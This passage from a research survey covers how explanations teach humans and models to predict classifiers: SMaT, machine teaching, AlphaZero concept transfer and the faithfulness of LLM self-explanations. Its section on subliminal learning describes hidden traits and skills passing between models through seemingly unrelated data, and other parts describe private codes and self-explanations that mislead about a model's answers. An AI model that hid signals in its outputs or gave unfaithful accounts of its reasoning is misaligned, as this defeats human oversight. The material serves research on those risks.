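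Language models seem more promising substitutes because they can read an explanation as a person would. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models mostly don't need explanations to predict a classifier's answers. They tested this on text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so giving the true answer every time would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored over 70% when it knew only the class names and had seen none of the classifier's answers. It must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

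Adding explanations changed the four language models' scores only slightly, whether the explanations were word scores, sentences or descriptions of the classifier's internal features. Three of the models improved slightly, and the fourth got worse. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models solve the task themselves and mostly ignore the explanations, but explanations with little useful information would produce the same result.

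One remedy is to give the classes neutral names, such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", so the student has to learn from the examples. Poché and colleagues then tried an empty explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every genuine explanation of the classifier's internal features. The student saw it only while learning, so keeping explanations out of the test doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, much as Pruthi and colleagues included trivial highlights.

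People and machines might benefit from different explanations for several reasons. Pruthi and colleagues' networks trained on thousands of reviews, and attention regularisation trained their attention to match the highlights. Their crowdworkers saw 40 reviews and had to decide for themselves what the highlights meant. People also forget, and participants in Hase and Bansal's study reported trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 examples.

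Hase and colleagues measured the disagreement by having three of the researchers take the language model's place on 600 cases. The researchers agreed with the model in 78% of cases about whether an explanation leaked, but in only 59% about whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. Both people and models were better at predicting answers from their own kind.

Another approach models human limitations explicitly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user that forgets, makes noisy judgements and trades accuracy against time. It matched people's individual answers better than simpler stand-ins in most conditions, and its average accuracy in each condition was typically within about 2 points of theirs. However, they had fitted it to those same people's answers, so predicting how new people will handle a new kind of explanation would be a harder test. *CoAX* (2026) applies a similar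 approach to attributions, basing its model on the reasoning strategies people reported using.

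## Explanations and examples optimised to teach

Pruthi and colleagues scored existing highlights by how much they helped a student model predict the teacher's outputs. A program can also optimise such a score directly, by searching for the explanations or examples that raise it most.

Optimising the signal to teach can make it much more effective but also unreadable, because the score counts only correct predictions, and a student network may learn from patterns that mean nothing to a person.

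### Highlights adjusted to a student's errors

Fernandes and colleagues call their method Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). It adds an *explainer*, a component with adjustable settings that produces the highlights. The teacher stays fixed, and training alternates between two problems.

**The inner problem** is to train the student. For each input x, the student S minimises

L<sub>sim</sub>(S(x), T(x)) + β L<sub>expl</sub>(E<sub>S</sub>(x), E<sub>T</sub>(x)).

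The first term is the student's error in predicting the teacher's output T(x). The second is the mismatch between the explainer's highlights, E<sub>T</sub>(x), and highlights computed from the student's own attention, E<sub>S</sub>(x). β sets the weight of the second term.

**The outer problem** is to improve the explainer. Its settings change so as to reduce

L<sub>sim</sub>(S\*(x), T(x))

on other inputs, where S\* is the student that the inner problem produced. Highlights are absent from this formula, which removes most of the incentive for leakage. Fernandes and colleagues note that when researchers trained explainers for students who did see the explanation at test time, the explainers sometimes highlighted only punctuation or common function words, as a code for the answer.

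Solving the outer problem exactly would mean retraining a student after every small change to the explainer. SMaT uses a shortcut instead:

1. The student takes one ordinary training step.
2. The program calculates a further trial step, which depends on the current highlights.
3. It measures the trial student's error without highlights, works out how slightly different highlights would have changed that error, and adjusts the explainer accordingly.
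4. It discards the trial step, and the next round continues from the student in step 1.

Suppose the student is a single number, currently 0, and predicts the teacher best when it is 2. The explanation is also a number, currently 1, and each training step moves the student halfway towards it. The trial step takes the student to 0.5. Raising the explanation by 0.1 would have taken the student to 0.55, which is closer to 2, so the program raises the explanation. SMaT does the same calculation with many numbers at once.

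The explainer itself is simple. A Transformer has many attention *heads*, each of which scores the words of a text in its own way. People who use attention as an explanation usually average all the heads, or those in the last layer. SMaT learns a weight λ<sub>h</sub> for each head h and computes

E<sub>T</sub>(x) = softmax(Σ<sub>h</sub> λ<sub>h</sub> s<sub>h</sub>),

where s<sub>h</sub> contains the head's average raw score for each word, and softmax turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1. The weights λ<sub>h</sub> also add up to 1, but a different function, sparsemax, produces them and sets many to exactly zero. From the settings 1, 0.4 and −0.5, softmax would give weights of 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, while sparsemax gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

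For film reviews, the teacher had 48 heads, so the explainer had only 48 settings. These settings changed the weight given to scores the teacher already computed, which left little room for an arbitrary code.

### What the trained highlights achieved

The film-review teacher classified 91% of the test reviews correctly. Each cell in the table shows the median simulation accuracy of five students.

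| Highlights | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Gradient size | 81.7% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Gradient × input | 84.8% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, weighted by SMaT | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

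With 500 reviews, SMaT's highlights raised accuracy by almost ten points. Its students then outperformed those trained on 2,000 reviews with any other method except last-layer attention, which matched them. SMaT's lead over the best fixed method was between six and seven points with 500 reviews and fell to 1.4 points with 2,000. Its highlights therefore seem to help students learn from a few reviews something that matters less when they have more examples.

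As in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain could come from the student becoming a better judge of reviews. That alone could raise agreement to at most 91%, but agreement reached 92.8%. Because there are only two possible answers, the student must have repeated the teacher's errors on at least 1.8% of reviews, or about a fifth of those errors. Some of those reviews may be misleading enough to fool any classifier. The experiment also lacked the random highlights that were so informative in Pruthi and colleagues' work.

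The gains were smaller on the CIFAR-100 photographs. With 2,250 images, students scored 81.2% without highlights, 82.5% with equally weighted attention and 83.1% with SMaT. With 9,000 images, SMaT beat equally weighted attention by 0.04 points.

A third task was to predict a network's ratings of translations, scored by the correlation between the student's and teacher's ratings. SMaT came first with 2,100 and 4,200 examples, but with 8,400 it scored 0.856, behind plain gradient size at 0.864. Fernandes and colleagues put this down to chance in which examples the students received. Sparsemax was crucial on this task. With 4,200 examples, it gave a correlation of 0.863, compared with 0.744 for softmax and 0.772 for no highlights.

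They also checked whether the highlights resembled people's own reasons. On another set of film reviews, where people had marked the important words, they measured how often a marked word outscored an unmarked one. Guessing would give 0.5. SMaT scored 0.73, equally weighted attention 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53. Choosing the single best attention head using people's markings gave 0.75, so SMaT came close without them. Three volunteers who compared highlights on photographs also preferred SMaT's. On translations, SMaT did about as well as scoring words by gradient size.

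This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. It does show that training the highlights to teach a student network had not made them strange to people. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations by simulatability alone.

SMaT outputs a saliency map, so teaching and attribution can be combined. SMaT uses teaching to select among the possible maps, but a user who wants to predict the network's decision on the next review still has to learn from many highlighted examples.

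### Choosing examples for a particular learner

A lesson can also consist only of ordinary examples. In *machine teaching*, a program starts from a known rule and looks for training examples that will lead a learner to it, the reverse of ordinary machine learning. The program needs a model of the learner to choose these examples.

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) model a person learning to identify species from photographs. The learner holds one hypothesis until it gives a wrong answer, then switches at random to another, favouring those that fit the earlier photographs. Their program builds the lesson by repeatedly adding the photograph that most reduces the learner's expected error.

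After each answer, people also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that matter for identifying the species, such as the white spots on a queen butterfly's wings. An attribution method applied to an image classifier produced these heatmaps. The program tended to choose photographs of typical specimens with compact heatmaps, which are easier to understand. On average, people taught this way did better on new photographs than people taught by earlier methods. The labels were the true species, but the same procedure could use a classifier's answers instead.

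*Bayesian teaching* is a related account, which *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies to explanation in general. It requires a target for the learner to infer, a set of possible explanations, a model of how the learner's beliefs change, and a rule for selecting the explanation. Milli and colleagues give the version that Shafto and colleagues developed in cognitive science:

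P<sub>teacher</sub>(e | c) ∝ P<sub>student</sub>(c | e)<sup>α</sup>,

P<sub>student</sub>(c | e) ∝ P<sub>teacher</sub>(e | c) P(c).

Here c is the concept, e is the set of examples, and P(c) is the student's belief before the lesson. In the first equation, the teacher is more likely to choose examples that make the student more confident in the correct concept, and a larger α strengthens this preference. In the second equation, the student takes into account that the teacher chose the examples.

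The loan network can be the concept to teach, and the student can be the one who already knows that the rule is "at least k of the three facts". Suppose this student considers k = 1, 2 and 3 equally likely and begins by assuming that the examples are random. The teacher may show two applicants with different numbers of facts, and the network's decision on each.

| Applicants shown | Values of k still possible | Student's belief in k = 2 | Chance of choosing this pair, α = 1 | Chance, α = 4 |
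|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, refused; two facts, approved | 2 | 1 | 30% | 79% |
| Any of four other pairs | 2 and one other | 1/2 | 15% each | 5% each |
| No facts, refused; three facts, approved | 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 10% | 1% |

A student who knows that the examples were chosen deliberately can learn more from fewer of them. If the student sees one approved applicant with two facts, and that applicant was chosen at random, k = 1 and k = 2 remain equally likely. But a helpful teacher whose rule was k = 1 would more often have shown an approved applicant with just one fact, so with α = 1, the student's belief in k = 2 rises from 50% to 57%. If the teacher always picks the best single example, it rises to 100%.

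All this depends on having the right model of the student, because the best lesson for one student can mislead another. Suppose a different student assumes that one fact decides everything, and the lesson consists of a refused applicant with only a steady income and an approved one with a steady income and no missed payments. The student rules out income, because the first applicant had it and was refused, and long residence, because the second lacked it and was approved. The student then concludes that payment record decides everything, which is wrong for two of the eight kinds of applicant.

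Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, criticise machine teaching because its theoretical results often assume that the teacher knows the student's background knowledge and even learning rate, which makes them hard to apply to real people. They instead teach people rules that a program has learned. Earlier work by the same group had found that explanations of such rules could improve or damage people's understanding of a simple game, depending on how complicated the rules were to state and to carry out. In the new study, people without programming experience learned to sort objects efficiently. Those who learned to merge two sorted groups before learning to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order. A program that chooses the best set of examples but ignores their order can therefore miss part of what makes a lesson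 effective.

Yang and colleagues show why the student's starting beliefs matter for explaining an image classifier. Without explanations, people expected the classifier to label pictures as they would themselves. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching moved them away from that belief and improved their predictions. Whole images were most useful for predicting the classifier's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while saliency maps, which show what the classifier responded to, helped people notice its errors in familiar ones. For example, someone who knows what a barn looks like learns little from more pictures of barns, but a saliency map may show them why the classifier labelled a barn "flagpole".

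### Lessons that turn into codes

A student who draws conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples relies on a shared convention, which can become a code if taken far enough. The loan teacher and student could agree that an approved applicant with all three facts means k = 2, and that a refused applicant with none means k = 1. The student would then need only one example to get a perfect score, even though neither example would help anyone outside the agreement tell the rules apart.

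Researchers in machine teaching call these solutions "coding tricks", and Milli and colleagues list several attempts to rule them out. One requires the student to succeed even when someone adds more true examples to the lesson. The loan code fails this test, because a student shown both applicants would not know which message to accept. But researchers have not agreed on how to define a coding trick.

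Milli and colleagues suspected that the usual way of training two networks together encourages such codes. In *joint* training, the teacher and student networks change at the same time to reduce the student's error, and nothing prevents them from settling on a picture of a giraffe as the sign for "dog". Milli and colleagues instead train the student first, on random examples of each concept, and then fix its weights while the teacher learns to choose examples for it. A student that has seen only dogs as examples of "dog" will not infer "dog" from a giraffe, so the teacher has to use dogs too. The two stages correspond to applying the student's equation once and then the teacher's.

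They tested both kinds of training on concepts for which people have an obvious teaching strategy. For shapes that varied in size, colour, outline and border, the obvious way to teach "red" is to show two shapes that have only redness in common. The table shows how often each teacher used the obvious strategy. The last row covers animal categories, where the best way to teach "ape" is to pick two apes from different branches of the family, such as an orangutan and a siamang.

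| Concepts | Trained in two stages | Random examples | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of shapes | 87% | 36% | 0% |
| Categories of animals | 100% | not stated | at most 20% |

In the rectangle task, the student network did as well with joint training as with two-stage training, and both kinds of student could infer the rectangle from two points. However, only the two-stage teacher's points were close to opposite corners.

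In a later variation, further rounds of training each network against the other made the examples no more readable. In another, the student was first trained on random examples and then both networks were trained jointly, which brought back the unreadable examples. Training the student on random examples first is therefore not enough to keep the teacher's examples readable if the student can later adapt to the teacher.

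Milli and colleagues also tested the two-stage examples on people. On the shapes task, people taught with them classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for random examples. In another task, each concept was a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two values. People identified 18% of these concepts after seeing the network's examples and 8% after seeing random ones.

These gains are real but modest, and the network student did much better. Many people apparently assumed that a concept had one typical length, so when they saw a short line and a long one, they expected medium lines to belong as well. The teacher had adapted to a network that did not make this assumption. Nobody tested jointly trained examples on people, so the claim that they are unreadable rests on comparing them with sensible strategies.

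Joint training does not always produce a private code. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained two networks together so that one could signal to the other which image it had been given. The resulting signals were partly interpretable and worked for kinds of object that neither network had been trained on. Signals that must work for many new cases may need to follow the visible features of objects, which people can recognise too. Dessì and colleagues studied messages about images rather than examples of a concept, so their result limits the claim of Milli and colleagues but does not contradict the experiments behind it.

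### Lessons hidden in unrelated data

Training examples can teach a model something that people can't see in them, even when nobody has optimised the examples to do so. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy names cats more often than it did before training.

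Readable text can also carry such a signal, and the text's meaning may not matter. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used a model with a favourite animal to paraphrase sentences faithfully. Training a student on paraphrases about unrelated subjects raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was still 18.1 points when the sentences contradicted the preference, although a person who read them carefully would have learned the opposite.

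Explanations of a network usually aim to teach its decisions, which is closer to teaching a skill than a taste. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. This teacher model then wrote word lists and answers to everyday requests, from which the researchers removed all digits and anything related to the task. A student trained on this text could partly predict the small network's outputs, although it had never seen any of that network's inputs or outputs. The student's R<sup>2</sup> was 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best linear formula.

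The result depended on soft targets, here the teacher's probabilities for the next word. With only the teacher's chosen words as targets, R<sup>2</sup> was 0. A simpler skill did transfer through the words alone. A model trained to count letters answered unrelated requests, and a student trained on its answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

A teacher can pass on a trait even without writing any text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, which a judge model had scored, and it picked up the judge's hidden trait through the scores.

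Several findings suggest that the signal lies in features that the two models share. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers between Qwen and OLMo models, in either direction. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of the teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This increase would be surprising if the signal depended on the meaning of the data.

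*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the subliminal learning effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different next words. Other work found that the student learns a *steering vector* (a fixed pattern added to its internal activity) similar to one that would produce the trait in the teacher.

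Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights instead of all of them. The transfer was weak when that addition was too small or too large, and it vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before the conversation. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model named wolves 50.4% of the time when given the same instructions as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, close to the original model's 8.9%.

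A failed transfer doesn't mean the data are harmless, however. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait even from data that had no effect on a student. When they changed how the student trained, some models that had seemed immune picked up the trait. They also report that some data can affect students from other model families, especially when it covers a broad range of subjects. The students may therefore be part of the reason transfer is fragile.

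Hu and colleagues' main result is that such a signal can sometimes become readable again. They looked for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the numbers. In theory, the instruction the teacher received fits best, because any instruction that leads to different probabilities predicts the teacher's data less well on average. Their program, SALVE, searches for it in three steps:

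1. It finds a list of numerical vectors that, put in place of an instruction, make the data as likely as possible.
2. It asks the model to state its instruction in words.
3. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

For lists of numbers from models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. Several standard search methods also found text that made the numbers more likely, but this text was gibberish and never named the animal. A method that used a language model's suggestions found readable instructions, but they did not explain the numbers.

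In these experiments the trait came from a sentence, so there was a sentence to recover. But Dubiński and colleagues found no instruction that gave a model the skills their students had learned, which suggests that some skills can't be conveyed by a short instruction.

When researchers test explanations with student networks, a gain in simulation accuracy may come from a signal no person could use. SMaT has some protection against this because its explainer has few parameters and its highlights look sensible. Free-text explanations written by the teacher have much less protection. Testing explanations on a student from another model family would help, since hidden signals seldom transfer between families, but testing them on people is better still.

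### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of student. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human experts lacked, and to teach the experts those ideas.

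The researchers used the network's internal activity, so their method isn't pedagogical in the 1995 sense. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the network's activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along worse ones. They looked for a set of weights, with as many zeros as possible, that scored the preferred continuation higher at each move. Each such set is a candidate concept, and the positions that fit it best are its *prototypes*.

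Most candidate concepts were of no use, so the researchers tested whether a network could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes, using AlphaZero's move probabilities as targets, and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Requiring a suitable student of this kind removed 97.6% of the concepts. A further filter removed 27.1% of the remainder because they were no easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's games than in terms of human games.

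A student that is an earlier version of the same network might pick up a signal people can't use, so testing with people was essential. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the prototypes, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured simulation accuracy.

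| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and mention that the puzzles may have led the players to look for unusual moves in general. The student networks had a comparison group that could rule this out, but the grandmasters did not. Showing that the grandmasters learned particular concepts would have required some of them to study random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. With four players and about 50 puzzles in each round, the study supports the claim that strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero better from its examples. It is weaker evidence that they acquired the concepts the researchers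 had isolated.

Those concepts are also hard to describe. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but concede that their descriptions may not capture it fully. Experts could learn from the examples even though nobody could state the lesson precisely.

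Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, start from statements that people can read. They asked language models why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to consist of *motifs*, simple tests that a position either passes or fails. A useful motif should hold in good positions that follow the better move. It should fail in positions that follow the worse move and in positions where the better move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. A motif's score is its accuracy on unseen positions from whichever of these three groups it does worst on.

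Most of the models' explanations described the board accurately but were useless as lessons. For instance, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positions a model had seen, but it was still true after a later mistake threw away the advantage. The eight models averaged 7.9%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of motifs that, among 200,000 positions, were more common in winning ones than in losing ones, and choose its explanations from that collection. The average rose to 23.5%, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, rose from 3.1% to 29.6%.

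Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind 59.9% of the time, though the margin of error included an even split. They were not tested on whether they could predict Stockfish's moves afterwards. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Stockfish may prefer a move for reasons that none of the motifs describe, even when the motifs would help a player choose it.

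## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Stockfish gives no reasons for its moves, so Press and Golubev had language models write them. A language model can also give reasons for its own answers. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and writes that the patient's age was decisive. A reader who believes this should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with an otherwise identical record, and can test that by giving the model the younger patient's record.

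Here the model is the teacher, its explanation is the teaching signal, and the student, or *predictor*, is a person or another language model. Yanda Chen and colleagues developed this kind of counterfactual simulation for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024). They measured how accurately predictors forecast a model's answers after reading its explanations, but did not measure the predictors' accuracy without the explanations.

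### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. After seeing a question and the model's answer, the predictor makes two forecasts for a changed version of the question, one without the model's explanation and one with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

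If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means predictors who read the explanations are always right, and a negative score means the explanations made their predictions worse. The same nine-point rise from 0.85 would give an NSG of 0.60, so readers need to know the accuracies as well as the score.

The choice of changed questions matters too. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the 2024 work, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gives their weights. The predictor must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after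 forty.

Mayne and colleagues mostly avoided these problems by pairing real records that differ in at most two features. Six of their datasets concern heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving a company, and customers' responses to bank marketing. A seventh contains computer-generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. The researchers tested 18 models from five families and averaged the results over five predictor models. The table shows five of the 18 models.

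| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Every predictor wrong after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

All 18 models' explanations helped on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest models scored worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. The subject made a bigger difference, with average NSG ranging from 43% for diabetes to only 6% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made forecasts clearly worse (−30%).

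Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with the 36% achieved with its explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between 36% and a perfect score.

The gains also depended on the predictors' own weaknesses. Without explanations, predictors overestimated how often answers would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, compared with 18% when it had explanations. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

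For between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five predictors made a wrong forecast. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", although some of the predictors might have been wrong without them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited the equal numbers and a preference for not intervening. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men.

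In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Models may therefore have trouble describing how they weigh the facts that matter to a task, rather than be hiding social bias. There were exceptions, such as an income prediction by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that changed with race and marital status, neither of which its explanation mentioned.

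### From useful to faithful

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. But an explanation can help an observer predict the model without being faithful, as the counting and pairs networks showed.

An explanation may help a predictor simply by teaching it about the task. Suppose a model writes that a flat ST segment, a feature of a heart recording, suggests heart disease. A predictor that didn't know this can now make better forecasts, but it could have learned the same thing from a medical textbook.

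The predictors' knowledge of the correct answers can't account for much of the gain in this experiment, because the models were often wrong. Qwen 3 32B was right about 55% of the time on the six datasets with recorded outcomes. A predictor that always gave the recorded outcome would have matched Qwen's answers about 55% of the time, below the 71% that predictors achieved without explanations. But the predictors could still have learned how language models in general tend to judge such cases.

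Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

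The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. When the record was changed to show more education and a longer time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five predictors forecast each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

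Cases like this are evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model. But other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote them.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the other models were explaining their own answers and had never studied the model being predicted. An outsider that had seen many of that model's answers might have done as well.

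### Reasons in words compared with attributions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests attributions and models' own explanations in the same way. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

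The attributions came from MExGen, which changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the model's answer. Hong and Roth put the highest-scoring sentence or word into a template stating that the model mainly relied on it. For comparison, they had the models reason step by step before answering, or justify an answer afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of forecasts that exactly matched the model's answer.

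| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top attributed sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top attributed word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Attribution did better than the models' justifications when it selected a whole sentence, but was useless when it selected a single word. The choice of sentence also mattered: for Llama, the top attributed sentence added 16.9 points, while randomly chosen sentences added only 4.5.

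However, the predictor's prompt, as printed in the paper, contains both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore help by revealing part of the passage. Even a random sentence helped a little, which fits this explanation. Step-by-step reasoning can reveal even more. In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already contains the remark that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The predictor correctly forecast that the model would give no answer.

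Revealing the passage can't fully explain the gains, since the justifications written afterwards also drew on it and helped much less. The wording also seems to matter, because adding the top word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama even though it removed no information. With another predictor, DeepSeek-R1, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. The advantage of reasoning over attribution is therefore better supported than the exact ranking of the other formats.

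Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to forecast another model's answers.

| Model being predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gains from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 and 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 and 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 and 21.8 |

A model's own reasoning was always best, but only by 0.4 to 5 points, so most of what the predictor learned must have been about the passage or the task, much as in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues.

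In a further test, Hong and Roth followed the method of Pruthi and colleagues and trained a smaller language model as the student. One version learned from the teacher's answers alone, and the other from the answers and explanations. In the final test, both saw the passage but no explanation. For Llama, training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points, while training on the top attributed sentence subtracted 1.0. For Mistral, justifications written afterwards helped more (+4.3) than step-by-step reasoning (+3.3), and the attributed sentence made no difference.

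Attributed sentences came second when a predictor read them, but had no benefit or did slight harm when a student trained on them. This is what we would expect if they helped the predictor mainly by revealing the passage, which the students could already read. Step-by-step reasoning did help the students, so its value can't come only from revealing the passage. However, it may have made the students better readers in general, rather than better at predicting one teacher.

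The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not extend to other tasks. Mayne and colleagues compared Qwen models' reasoning with the explanations the models wrote for users, and found that the explanations helped predictors more. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made its useful parts harder to find.

### What people gained

In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. The questions had yes/no answers and required some general knowledge. The researchers changed them in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

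Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer were about equally useful to each predictor.

People gained far less from the explanations. The 28 participants forecast GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct forecasts out of 700. Practice could account for a difference this small, since people saw the explanations in the second phase. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

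People did best when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant abandoned a correct forecast and concluded instead that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

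The predictor models agreed with people's forecasts only about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. This is further evidence that language models are poor substitutes for people.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

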